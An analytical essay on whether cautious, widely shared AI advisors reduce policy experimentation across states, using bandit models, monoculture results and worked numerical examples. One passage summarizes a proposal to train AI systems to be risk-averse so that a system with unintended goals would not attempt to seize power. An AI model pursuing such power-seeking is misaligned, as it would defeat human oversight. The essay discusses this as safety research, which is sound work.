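# Risk-averse AI advice and the loss of policy experimentation

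## What is the worry, and what must be true for it to hold?

An AI advisor is an AI model that people consult before they make a decision themselves. Government agencies and firms increasingly consult such models, and a few companies supply most of them. One concern is that the models may favor safe options, and the same ones for everybody. Fewer institutions would then try unproven policies, and all institutions would learn less about which policies work. This concern connects research on how AI models handle risk with research on what happens when many organizations rely on one algorithm, which have mostly been separate.

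Suppose that fifty state education agencies each ask the same model whether to replace a known reading program with an untested one. Under the known program, pupils average 68 on a standard test. The new program looks equally likely to raise the average to 82 or lower it to 58, so its expected average is 70, two points higher. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gives AI models a similar choice, with the same scores of 82 and 58, in the role of a school superintendent. A cautious model tells each agency to keep the known program, because an expected gain of two points does not justify an even chance of losing ten. That is defensible advice for any one agency, but if all fifty follow it, no state learns whether the new program raises scores or lowers them.

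Now suppose one state tries the program first, and that it works the same way everywhere. There is a 50% chance that it succeeds, in which case the other 49 states copy it and gain 14 points each. If it fails, they don't adopt it and lose nothing. Those 49 states gain an average of seven points each, while only one state bears the risk. The first state also learns from the trial and can go back after a bad year, so even an agency acting alone has some reason to experiment. It has much less reason to consider the other states' gains, and a model that answers one agency at a time may not take them into account either.

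### Risk aversion and the variance penalty

A risk-averse decision-maker prefers a surer result to a gamble with an equal or somewhat higher average result. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems safer, gives the example of taking $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) work through the case of a target agent that assigns x dollars a utility of −e^(−0.01x), so each extra dollar matters less to it than the one before. To that agent, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth the same as about $38 for sure, whereas a risk-neutral agent, which considers only averages, would value it at $50.

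A variance penalty lowers an option's score by an amount that grows with the spread of its possible results. It gives nearly the same answer for the coin flip. The flip averages $50, and its variance (the average squared distance from that figure) is 2,500. Multiplying the variance by 0.005, half the agent's coefficient of 0.01, gives a penalty of $12.50, which leaves $37.50. In the reading example, the new program's possible scores lie 12 points either side of 70. An advisor that deducts a quarter of that distance gives the new program 67 and recommends the old one, which scores 68.

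Such a penalty may be justified, since a fall to 58 may hurt pupils more than a rise to 82 would help them. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) point out in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* that people dislike spread for more than one reason. Some care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about reaching the best. Others accept a fair coin flip and balk only when they are unsure of the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Untested policies rarely have known odds, so an advisor that accepts fair gambles might still mark them down for thin evidence, with the same result for the fifty states.

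### Monoculture and exploration

In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or model, while in a polyculture they rely on different algorithms or judgments. The terms come from farming, where a single pest can destroy a region planted with one crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) includes the usual objection to algorithmic monoculture, that a shared algorithm can fail everywhere at once, even if it is more accurate case by case. In *AI in Government*, prue (2025) applies this objection to the state, describing a scenario in which several governments' AI systems all misread the same military drills as preparation for war. Another common objection is that a shared hiring or lending algorithm can shut the same people out everywhere.

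The reading example involves neither problem, since the model made no error and each agency got reasonable advice. The states instead lose exploration, which means choosing an uncertain option partly to learn how good it is. The opposite is exploitation, which means choosing the option that looks best on present evidence, like going back to a restaurant one already likes. Mathematicians study the trade-off through the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses among several machines and sees only the payout of the machine just played. A greedy player always picks the machine with the highest estimated payout so far and gives no weight to learning. If the best machine happens to pay badly in its first few rounds, a greedy player may never return to it.

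Greed and risk aversion are separate possible faults. If the known reading program's average were 72 instead of 68, even a risk-neutral advisor would tell every state to keep it, because the untested program's expected average is 70. The variance penalty adds cases in which the advisor rejects the untested option even though it has the better average.

The objection that monoculture might reduce exploration is surprisingly new. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (April 2026), Hedden and Raghavan reviewed the case against monoculture and found that this objection "has not been developed in the literature". They credit Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues with a very brief earlier mention in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023). They also call it "perhaps the most compelling" objection, which carries some weight because they reject or qualify most of the others and conclude that monoculture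 is less troubling than its critics suppose. Their models concern greedy choice rather than risk aversion, and most are about hiring. Policy looks like a harder case in one respect, because fifty states can all keep the same reading program, whereas two firms cannot hire the same candidate, so some firms must take a chance on people lower down the shared list.

### Two things called variance

The word "variance" is ambiguous here because it can describe one policy or many institutions. The spread of a policy is the range of results it might produce (58 or 82 in the example). Heterogeneity is the difference between institutions' policies at a given time. If fifty states all adopt the untested program, they take on a lot of spread but have no heterogeneity. Running a different, long-established program in each state would create a lot of heterogeneity with little spread.

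An advisor can penalize spread without making institutions more alike. If it tells each state to keep its present program, the existing differences remain, but no new ones appear. For homogenization, in which institutions' choices become more similar over time, the advisor would also have to steer everyone toward the same well-proven program. (Studies of hiring algorithms use "outcome homogenization" more narrowly. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes it as the same individuals getting the same decision from separately deployed models.) There may also be little left to learn from the existing differences. If evaluators have already measured all fifty established programs well, continuing them adds less knowledge than one state's trial of something new.

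### The argument in four claims

1. AI advisors penalize variance, in the sense of spread.
2. They give different institutions similar advice.
3. Institutions follow the advice, and would have chosen more variously without it.
4. The variety that disappears is variety from which other institutions would have learned.

If advisors do not penalize variance, the model recommends the reading program with the higher average, and all fifty states switch at once. They learn a lot, but they run an even chance that pupils in every state lose ten points, and they might have learned as much from trials in a handful of states. The worry would be smaller in this case, but the loss from greedy choice would remain. Advisors may well not penalize variance, since most of the recent models Mikaelson and colleagues tested were close to risk-neutral on gambles with stated odds.

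Agencies that share a model do not necessarily get similar advice. The advisor that scores the new program at 67 would advise a state at 68 to stay and a state at 60 to switch, and other states could then learn from the struggling state's trial. Conversely, fifty models from fifty companies might all recommend staying. If each of fifty agencies has an independent one-in-twenty chance of trying the program, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. If all fifty follow a single recommendation that has a one-in-twenty chance of being "try it", the chance is 5%. Institutions can therefore be very cautious on average and still explore, provided that they are not all cautious about the same things at the same time. One trial may not settle the matter where results are noisy, but it provides some evidence.

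For the worry to hold, institutions must follow the advice, which they may not do even if they like it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants make a donation decision after talking with an AI chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI advisors as more rational and trustworthy than the human ones, but also as more sycophantic, and donations did not differ across the three groups. Individual donors in an experiment are very different from state agencies, so the result mainly shows that people can approve of an advisor without being influenced by it. The worry also fails if agencies would have been just as risk-averse without AI. Clatterbuck and colleagues report robust evidence that most people are at least somewhat risk-averse in most situations, and if an agency head would have kept the old program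 anyway, AI advice to keep it changes nothing. Partial compliance weakens the argument as well, since Hedden and Raghavan note that a shared algorithm can still yield enough learning if a fraction of people do not strictly follow it.

The remaining claim concerns informational spillover, meaning what other institutions learn from one institution's trial. For spillover to occur, someone has to measure the results, other states have to look at them, and results from Vermont's schools have to be relevant to schools in Texas. Much of the variety among real institutions may not meet these conditions. Some states may use different programs only because nobody has reviewed an old contract. If a shared advisor moves them all to the best-proven program, pupils benefit and nobody loses any knowledge. The same is true if a national study would have tested the new program regardless of what the states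 did.

### Acting, gambling and advising

Research on "risk-averse AI" covers three kinds of behavior: what a model advises, how it acts with its own resources, and which gambles it picks in a test. Evidence about one may be of little use for predicting another. The fifty agencies are affected by a model's advice, but much of the research concerns the other two behaviors.

Forethought proposes that developers train AI systems to be cautious about resources under their own control, so that a system with goals its developers never intended would prefer small, reliable payments to a risky attempt to seize power. The proposal does not require cautious advice. Forethought argues that the same system could handle a client's wealth in a risk-neutral way if its pay rewarded that, much as hedge funds use bonuses to get cautious traders to take bolder positions with the fund's money. However, when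 Dhoot and colleagues trained two of Google's Gemma models to be cautious with their own money, the caution carried over strongly to hours of computing time and more weakly to money for another user. Some of the caution that developers instill for safety could therefore affect what a model does for its users, though this evidence too comes from choices between options in a test.

Gambling here means choosing between a sure amount and a lottery. It is the easiest of the three behaviors to measure, and a model's choices can depend on who receives the prize. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, valued the flip at 9.6 tokens when choosing for itself and 7.8 when choosing for a human, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol valued it the same in both cases. The researchers caution that such choices may not predict what models do when they carry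 out tasks themselves.

Advice differs from both because a person decides what to do with the model's answer, and because the choice is rarely limited to two options. The superintendent in Mikaelson and colleagues' question must pick one curriculum for the whole district. A real advisor could suggest trying the new one in ten schools first, or asking whether a neighboring state has already tried it. In a similar question about a teachers' pension fund, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 picked the safe fund and added that a blend of investments would probably be better if the rules allowed one. A model that regularly answers this way would look risk-averse on the test, but might still advise a state agency to run a pilot.

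## How does cautious advice reduce what a society learns?

A state that keeps its old reading program for another year gets another year of scores from the old program and none from the new one. Bandit problems model this kind of choice. In each round, the player picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward from that arm. Researchers judge a strategy by its regret, which is the expected total reward from always choosing the best arm minus the expected total reward from the player's choices. If the player settles on the wrong arm, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Under the best strategies, it grows only with the logarithm of that number, so regret after a million rounds is about twice the regret after a thousand.

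### Greedy choice and the upper-confidence-bound rule

Suppose two arms each pay either 1 or 0, and the chance of a 1 is 60% for the better arm and 40% for the worse one. A greedy player tries each arm once and then always picks the one with the higher average. The better arm has a 40% chance of paying 0 on its only trial, and the worse arm has a 40% chance of paying 1, so both happen 16% of the time. The better arm's average is then 0 and the worse arm's average can never fall to 0, so the player never tries the better arm again. Playing longer does not correct the mistake, because the player gets no new results from the better arm.

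The simplest remedy, which Foster and Rakhlin (2023) analyze in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, is to pick an arm at random in some rounds. The upper-confidence-bound rule is more selective, since it treats each arm as if it were as good as the results so far allow. Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a standard version called UCB1:

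1. Try each arm once.
2. Work out each arm's average payoff so far.
3. Add a bonus to each average, which is large for an arm with few results and shrinks as results accumulate.
4. Pick the arm with the highest total, record what it pays, and go back to step 2.

The bonus is √(η/n), where n is the number of results from that arm and η (eta) sets the degree of optimism. Suppose η is 1, the old reading program has 100 results averaging 0.55, and the new one has four results averaging 0.40. A greedy player picks the old program. The optimistic rule picks the new one, because the bonuses raise the old program's total to 0.65 and the new program's to 0.90. If the new program still averages 0.40 after 100 results, its total falls to 0.50, below the old program's 0.65, and the rule switches back to the old program.

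A cautious advisor might subtract the same amount instead of adding it. The old program then gets 0.45 and the new one gets 0, the lowest possible payoff. Even if the new program's four results had averaged 0.60, this advisor would keep the old one, because 0.60 minus 0.50 is only 0.10, whereas a greedy player would switch. The deduction reflects a lack of evidence, so it shrinks as results come in. An untried policy can also face a penalty for varying from year to year, which would remain even with more results.

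### When many cautious agents share one record

*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what happens when a long line of people each make one such choice. Its motivating example is customers and product reviews, but the set-up also resembles agencies that read each other's evaluations. Agents choose between two options, called arms, that each yield a payoff of 0 or 1. Everyone starts with the same N early results from each arm. Agents arrive one at a time, see every earlier choice and payoff, and pick the arm that looks best to them, without caring about those who come later. The paper defines a learning failure as all but a few agents picking the worse arm. In the most extreme case, nobody picks the better arm after the early results.

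For greedy agents, they proved that the chance of this extreme failure is at least

c/√N,

where c is a constant that depends on how far the arms' true averages are from 0 and 1. The bound applies when the gap between the arms is small enough that the early results do not settle the matter, which means a gap of roughly 1/√N or less. With larger gaps the guaranteed risk falls quickly. Where it applies, quadrupling the early evidence only halves the guaranteed risk. The older textbook argument, in which every early result from the better arm happens to be 0, gives a far weaker guarantee. If the better arm pays half the time, ten zeros in a row have a chance of about one in a thousand, and a hundred in a row practically never happen.

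The proof relies on two unlucky events happening together. First, the better arm's early results are somewhat low, which is quite likely when N is modest. Second, the worse arm's average never falls below a threshold slightly under its true value, however long people use it, which has a probability of about 1/√N. When both happen, the better arm permanently looks worse. Regret is then at least a constant times T, the number of agents, so each additional agent adds to the expected loss.

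Pessimistic agents, who score each arm at its average minus √(η/n), do no better than greedy ones. Banihashem and colleagues proved the same c/√N bound for any degree of pessimism, even when it varies between agents, provided that N is large compared with the highest η. This is because each new result from the favored arm shrinks its deduction and makes it look safer, while the neglected arm keeps the deduction it started with. The bound is only a minimum probability of failure, and pessimists failed more often than greedy agents in the researchers' simulations. The model also assumes that both arms start with equally long records. A real untested policy starts with a much shorter record than the established one, so pessimism should do more damage in practice than the theorem implies.

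The same researchers suggest that an agent's score for an arm can represent the smallest sure payment the agent would accept in place of that arm, which makes pessimism a moderate form of risk aversion. Under this interpretation, the theorem implies that a society of risk-neutral but greedy agents already has a serious learning problem, and that making them risk-averse does not solve it and probably makes it worse.

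Optimism helps, but if everyone has the same fixed, moderate degree of it, some risk of failure remains, and it shrinks exponentially as η rises. UCB1 avoids the problem by letting η grow with the logarithm of T. Remarkably, not everyone needs to be an optimist. If each agent has an independent chance q of being one, then for a given gap between the arms total regret is at most on the order of

T·e^(−kη) + η/q,

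where k is another constant. The part that grows with T becomes tiny as the optimists become more optimistic. The other part does not grow with T at all. It is a one-time cost of waiting for enough optimists to come along, and halving their share doubles it. Once they have tried the better arm often enough, its record is good enough to persuade the pessimists too. "Often enough" means a number of results proportional to one over the square of the gap, which can be large, though a single state's program produces a result for every pupil.

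This gives some support to Hedden and Raghavan's remark that a shared algorithm may do little harm if some people don't follow it. However, those people must be drawn to options with little evidence behind them. An agency that ignores an advisor because it prefers its old program adds nothing to what others learn. If there is only one advisor, the optimists must be people who don't follow it, or the advisor must be optimistic with some of its clients.

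One of the paper's results is a bound with no unknown constants. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everyone's initial beliefs are accurate, and the new arm's expected payoff is 0.1 below the old arm's, there is at least a 10% chance that greedy agents never try the new arm. The expected gap starts at 0.1 and stays there on average as news arrives, because nobody can predict whether the news will be good or bad. Agents try the new arm only once the gap has fallen to zero or below, so the histories in which nobody ever tries it must account for the whole average of 0.1. Since the gap can never exceed 1, these histories must have a probability of at least 10%. If the two arms' qualities are unrelated, an excellent new arm is as likely to go untried as a poor one, because results from the old arm give no information about the new one.

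Real agencies make more than one decision, so they have some private reason to experiment. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) gives each agent a short run of choices; one example is a person who prompts an AI model several times. The paper shows that when payoffs are noisy, learning still fails with positive probability for any fixed number of choices per agent, whether agents care about their total, best or worst result. If payoffs were perfectly predictable and agents cared only about their best result, the first agent would try both options and everyone would then know which was better.

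A stronger objection is that states differ. A program that looks poor for Vermont may look best for Texas, and Texas's greedy choice then produces evidence that Vermont can use. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when greedy choice succeeds. It gets stuck when there is a "decoy", and succeeds when there is none. A decoy is a false but possible account of the world in which an inferior option is the best one and gives the same results as it does in reality, so using that option can never expose the error. Differences between decision-makers can remove decoys, but only if results depend on circumstances in a simple, known way. For example, if a program's effect is a weighted sum of class size and family income, and states vary enough in both, greedy states can learn the weights. If researchers know only that similar states get similar results,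 greedy choice fails in almost all cases. Education policy is probably closer to this second case, though that is a guess about how well results transfer.

### A policy that pays 50 and one that might pay 70

A small example separates the effect of risk aversion from that of greed. Each of fifty states has a policy that reliably yields a benefit of 50 a year. A new policy would yield either 70 a year, with probability 0.3, or 45. The yield would be the same in every state, and a one-year trial would reveal it.

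The new policy's average is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 45 = 52.5, and its variance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 25² = 131.25. A risk-neutral advisor recommends it. An advisor that penalizes variance rejects it if the penalty per unit of variance exceeds 2.5/131.25, or about 0.019. At a penalty of 0.02, the new policy scores 52.5 − 2.625 = 49.875, just below the current policy's 50. If all fifty states follow that advice, they never find out whether the new policy is better, and each gives up an average gain of 6 in every later year (a 30% chance of an extra 20).

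Suppose the new policy were slightly worse, paying 70 with probability 0.2 and 44 otherwise, for an average of 49.2. A risk-neutral advisor that compares this year's averages would now also reject it. Yet a state that tries the policy loses only 0.8 on average, and its trial has a 20% chance of showing the other 49 states how to gain 20 a year each. That chance is worth 4 a year to each of them, or 196 in total.

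| | 70 with probability 0.3, otherwise 45 | 70 with probability 0.2, otherwise 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Average in the trial year | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Average gain or loss in the trial year | +2.5 | −0.8 |
| Gain per later year to the state that tries it | 6 | 4 |
| Gain per later year to the other 49 | 294 | 196 |
| Advisor with a penalty of 0.02 | reject | reject |
| Risk-neutral, greedy advisor | try | reject |
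| Risk-neutral, far-sighted advisor | try | try |

An advisor without risk aversion therefore recommends an untried policy only when its average outcome beats the known policy's. The other policies stay untried, so removing risk aversion does not restore exploration. In this example they are never tried, because the known policy always yields exactly 50 and no new information can change the comparison.

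The figure of 196 holds only if every state hears of the result, believes it and can use it. If only one state in ten can, the gain is still nearly 20 a year against a one-time loss of 0.8. A bigger weakness of the example is that a state that looks ahead would try the policy for its own sake, because it too gains 4 a year after losing 0.8. The advisor's fault here is therefore short-sightedness rather than indifference to the neighbors. The neighbors matter more when the expected loss from a trial is larger. If the bad outcome yielded 35 instead of 44, a trial would lose 8 on average, and the state would need two years after the trial to recover that. An agency head who expects to leave in a year would refuse, though the other states would gain 196 in the first year after the trial.

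### Waiting for someone else to try

Far-sighted states have a different reason to hold back. They can learn from a neighbor's trial without running their own. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) extends the bandit problem to several players who watch each other. In this model, information is a public good, and each player would like the others to provide it.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the example of health authorities deciding how many patients should receive a new drug. In their model, an established drug has a known benefit. The new drug either succeeds occasionally, which makes it better on average than the established one, or never works. The first success anywhere proves to everyone that the new drug is good. Until then, each month without a success makes all the authorities more doubtful, and the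 question is how doubtful they must be before they give up on it.

Suppose that the old drug yields 50 a year, and that a good new drug yields 70 on average and produces a success about once every two years for each authority that uses it. Suppose also that authorities discount the future at 5% a year. The formulas then imply that a greedy authority uses the new drug only if it is at least 71% sure that the drug is good. A far-sighted authority acting alone continues until its confidence falls to about 19%. Fifty authorities cooperating for their joint benefit would continue until their confidence fell to about 0.5%.

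When the fifty authorities act separately and all behave alike, they stop at 19%, just as a single authority would, so the other 49 add nothing to the total amount of experimentation. If they start at even odds and see no success, they give up after about three authority-years of trials in all, while cooperating authorities would continue for more than ten. As a result, separate authorities abandon a good drug about 23% of the time, and cooperating ones about 0.5% of the time. Keller and colleagues found that separate authorities could do better by taking turns, and could get close to the ideal amount of experimentation by swapping roles ever more often, but would still gather the evidence too slowly.

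Bolton and Harris describe an encouragement effect that works against free-riding. A player may experiment now because good early results will lead others to experiment, and the player can then learn from them. The effect disappears in the drug model because a single success leaves the pioneer nothing more to learn. It may be strong where knowledge builds on earlier knowledge. Li (2021), in *Strategic Exploration for Innovation*, models innovators whose discoveries help each other and finds that the resulting feedback loop can substantially reduce free-riding.

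These models imply that an AI advisor could be risk-neutral, patient and entirely loyal to its client, and still recommend too few trials. If it knew that a neighboring state would soon test the new drug, its best advice to the client might well be to wait. An advisor with clients in all fifty states could give each of them that advice. Political scientists have applied similar free-riding models to federal systems, where a central government can sometimes pay for trials that no state would run alone.

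### How organizations become cautious

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) describes a bias against exploration in organizations. Improving a familiar practice brings benefits soon, and to the department that did the work, while the benefits of a new practice are less certain, arrive later and often go to someone else. An organization that learns from feedback will therefore get better at what it already does, which makes the alternatives look worse by comparison, and it will eventually become very good at an inferior practice.

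March also simulated an organization of 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts. The organization has an official code of beliefs. People gradually adopt the code, and the code in turn adopts the beliefs of members whose views are more accurate overall. Eventually everyone agrees with the code, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops. March found that the final code was most accurate when people adopted it slowly, because the code can improve only by learning from people who still disagree with it. A mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners supplied much of the improvement, but the fast learners benefited, and nobody had an obvious personal reason to be slow. An AI model that advises agencies, and later learns from the results of the most successful ones, would play a similar role to the code.

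March argued that when many organizations compete, variability helps those trying to finish first, because only an exceptional result wins, but hurts those trying to avoid finishing last. An agency head who gets no credit for the best scores in the country, but loses the job over the worst, has good reason to want a cautious advisor. March expected that computers would, in many situations, be more useful for avoiding last place than for finishing first, because more data and more detailed analysis would probably improve the reliability of decisions faster than their average returns. That was a conjecture about the information technology of 1991, and it may not hold for models that can propose new policies as well as analyze old ones.

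Learners can also become cautious through experience, even if they have no preference for caution. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. Learners who repeat what went well and drop what went badly will eventually correct an overestimate of an option, because they keep trying it and get worse results than they expected. An underestimate persists because they avoid the option. Risky options are more likely to go badly at first, and new options have no earlier record to offset a bad result, so learners become biased against both.

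Denrell (2024) shows in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if the learner only samples less after bad results instead of stopping. In his example, an option's true average is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two results, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The ten later results dilute a good start, while a bad start still makes up two-thirds of the record. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative about 59% of the time. If the standard deviation is five times as large, so is the bias. Learners who correctly adjust for sample size are right on average, but most still underestimate the option.

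An advisor that summarizes the published record of past policies could inherit this bias even if it has no variance penalty of its own. States drop programs after a bad first year and keep evaluating those that started well, so a plain average of the evidence will make unusual programs look somewhat worse than they are. The size of the effect depends on how often governments stop programs early, and large planned evaluations of fixed length would avoid it. Denrell and March also warn that the protections against this bias, learning more slowly or forgetting bad results, make people more willing to try risky options but also make them stay longer with options that really are bad.

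### Two meanings of "safe"

The discussion so far has assumed that the safe choice is the same for every state. In practice, it may be either the state's current policy or the policy with the best evidence nationally. Cautious advice makes states more alike only in the second case.

Suppose fifty states use five different policies, ten states to each, and the policies yield 46, 48, 50, 52 and 54. If "safe" advice means keeping the present policy, all five policies remain in use and the average stays at 50. If it means adopting the best-documented policy, and that policy yields 54, all fifty states adopt it, which raises the average to 54 but leaves no variation between states. Neither kind of advice leads anyone to try a sixth policy.

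Which meaning prevails depends partly on how well one state's results predict another's. Suppose a state that copies the best policy can expect 54, but with a variance of 144 because local conditions differ. A risk-neutral advisor tells every state to switch. A penalty of 0.02 per unit of variance lowers the value of copying by 2.88 points, so the states at 46, 48 and 50 switch and those at 52 stay, which leaves two policies. A penalty of 0.05 lowers it by 7.2 points, so only the states at 46 switch, which leaves four. At 0.06, no state switches. In this case more caution means less homogenization, contrary to the usual worry. Better national evidence reduces the uncertainty about copying, and then even a very cautious advisor will tell every state to adopt the same policy.

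The homogenizing kind of caution improves average results by 4 points in the short run, but it does harm later if conditions change. In one version of March's simulation, the facts shifted from time to time. Once everyone shared the code's beliefs, nobody was left whose different beliefs happened to fit the new facts, and the code's accuracy eventually fell to the level of chance. A steady inflow of newcomers with their own beliefs prevented this. They knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they knew some things the others did not. By the same reasoning, the ten states at 52 may be useful to the rest as a comparison, in case the policy that now yields 54 stops working. That value is small if conditions are stable and zero if nobody compares results.

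### When caution is right

UCB1 begins by trying every arm once, which is a bad rule if one of the arms might kill the player. Banihashem and colleagues restrict payoffs to between 0 and 1, so a player who chooses badly loses at most one round's payoff. Their results do not cover options that could do far greater harm.

The case for a trial also depends on being able to go back. Keller and colleagues explicitly include the value of the option to return to the safe arm. In the second version of the 50-versus-70 example, that option makes a policy worth trying even though it is worse on average than the existing one. If the first state could never go back, it would lose 0.8 on average every year instead of gaining 4 in each later year, and it should refuse unless somebody compensates it. The other 49 states would still gain from watching, so compensation might be worthwhile. If all fifty adopted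 an irreversible policy together, none could act on what they learned.

Trials that could end in catastrophe require a different calculation. Ten years of gains to the other 49 states come to 1,960. If only averages matter, a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster would cancel this gain only if the disaster did 196,000 in harm, which is about 78 years of what all fifty states together gain from the known policy. A failed reading program would do far less harm than that. Releasing an engineered organism or removing a safeguard against bank runs might do that much, because the failure could spread across borders. The probability of disaster is also hardest to estimate for policies that nobody has tried, and if it is one in a hundred rather than an estimated one in a thousand, the expected harm is ten times larger. People may reasonably refuse such gambles even when the average outcome favors taking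 them.

Policy experiments raise a problem of fairness at any scale. Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can burden its present subjects while mainly benefiting later ones. Children who spend a year in a program that fails don't get the year back, even if the state can change the program the following September. This is a reason to keep trials small and to stop them early when results are bad, although stopping early also produces the biased records that Denrell describes. A flat variance penalty takes none of this into account, because it deducts the same amount for a given spread of outcomes whether ten schools or a whole state would bear the bad outcome, and whether the policy could be reversed the next year or never.

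## Is shared advice worse than separate advice, even when it is more accurate?

A shared AI advisor could do harm even if it judged options better than any agency's own staff and were not cautious at all. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan show that two employers can each have reason to switch to a shared, more accurate ranking of job candidates, yet end up worse off than if neither had switched.

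### Two employers and one ranking

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, independently of the other firm, or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose that there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. One standard model of imperfect rankings, the Mallows model, makes a list less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. If each wrong pair makes a firm's own list half as likely, the list has the best candidate on top 57% of the time. If each wrong pair divides the likelihood of the algorithm's list by 2.2 instead of 2, the figure for the algorithm is 60%. The formulas then give these average values for the person each firm hires:

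| | Firm B uses its own list | Firm B uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses its own list | 62.1 each | A gets 61.4, B gets 64.1 |
| Firm A uses the algorithm | A gets 64.1, B gets 61.4 | 61.9 each |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each gets 61.9 instead of the 62.1 it would get if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer. The average is highest, at about 62.7, when only one firm uses the algorithm.

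The loss arises because a second firm using the same list repeats the first firm's mistakes, whereas a separate list would give a strong candidate whom the first firm misjudged another chance. In the example, the best candidate ends up without a job 12.4% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% when they use their own lists. By the same logic, a committee filling two posts may do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day than to hire the runner-up from its first meeting.

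Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any accuracy of the firms' own lists, some more accurate algorithm sets this trap, provided that ranking errors meet two conditions:

1. When two independent lists disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list is better, on average, than the second choice on that list.
2. The firm that chooses second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate list.

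The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but some other models do not. One of these fills a list from the top down and is more likely to pick better candidates at each step. In that model, sharing a list has no effect. With 15 candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, a firm can even do better by using the same list as its competitor.

The trap also exists only in a narrow range of accuracy. In the three-candidate example, the algorithm must rank the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, one firm prefers to keep its own list, and above it, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm. The losses are usually small too, at 0.2% in the example above and about 4% in one that Kleinberg and Raghavan give with normally distributed errors. In their example with three firms, each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They could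 construct much worse cases, in which a bad hire costs more than the person produces and sharing turns a total gain into a total loss. Their result is best understood as a proof that better accuracy for each firm does not guarantee a better result for all of them, and it gives little reason to expect a large loss.

### Many employers

The effect can be much larger with many firms. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modeled a market with more applicants than jobs, where an applicant's score at a firm is their true value plus a random error. All firms make the same error in a monoculture, while each makes its own in a polyculture. The market settles on a common cutoff, and applicants get an offer from every firm where their score exceeds it. Whether an applicant gets any offer therefore depends on a single score in a monoculture and on the highest of many scores in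 a polyculture.

They proved that as the number of firms grows, firms in a polyculture come to hire only the best applicants, however inaccurate each firm's evaluations are. Suppose Alice is a better candidate than Bob, but Bob has a 25% chance of scoring higher in any one evaluation. In a monoculture, that chance stays at 25% no matter how many firms there are. With many separate evaluations, both candidates will get lucky at some firm, by about the same amount, so Alice's best score will almost always beat Bob's.

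This works only if very large errors are rare enough. The tail of the error distribution must be lighter than that of an exponential distribution, as it is for normal errors. Peng and Garg (2024), in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets*, showed that the result reverses with long-tailed errors. The highest scores then come from very large errors, and in a large enough market, ability has no effect on an applicant's chance of getting a job. Applicants also have a reason to like monoculture, because anyone who clears the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice.

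Something similar could happen with policies. If each state tries a new policy whenever its own staff rate it highly enough, a policy needs a high rating in only one state to get a trial. Most policies that get trials will be good if staff make moderate errors, but if a few staff make wild errors, most will be bad. A bad policy should still do less damage as a trial than as a permanent choice, because the state can measure the results and end it.

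### Competition and ensembles

An employer whose competitors all use the same list has a reason to use a different source, because it can then hire good people whom the list underrates. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) proved that when each firm picks its source of advice in its own interest, the firms' total result is always at least half of the best they could achieve together (a price of anarchy of at most 2). This holds for any number of firms and sources.

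The proof compares the people firms would hire under the best arrangement with the people they actually hire. Some of the first group will have gone to another firm that chose earlier. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the actual total is at least half of it too, because it includes them. Otherwise, at least half of the best total comes from people who were still available when their firm's turn came. Those firms could have hired them, or people at least as good on average, by switching to the advice they would use under the best arrangement. If no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

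Roughly, the theorem requires that a source of advice be at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly. If sources can be arbitrarily biased against better candidates, the loss has no limit. A loss of half is also large, although Hedden and Raghavan expect the actual loss to be much smaller outside contrived cases. They conclude that monoculture does only modest harm when firms are free to opt out.

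This reply is weaker for policy, because the proof depends on each firm keeping the benefit of being different. A state that tries something new gives most of the benefit to other states. In a deliberately extreme example, a known policy yields 1 a year, and each of ten untried policies has a 0.9% chance of yielding 100 a year and otherwise yields nothing. Each untried policy averages 0.9, so states that consider only this year's average never try any of them. If a few states tried all ten, they would have an 8.6% chance of finding at least one that works. Every state could then expect about 9.6 a year, so the ratio is far above 2.

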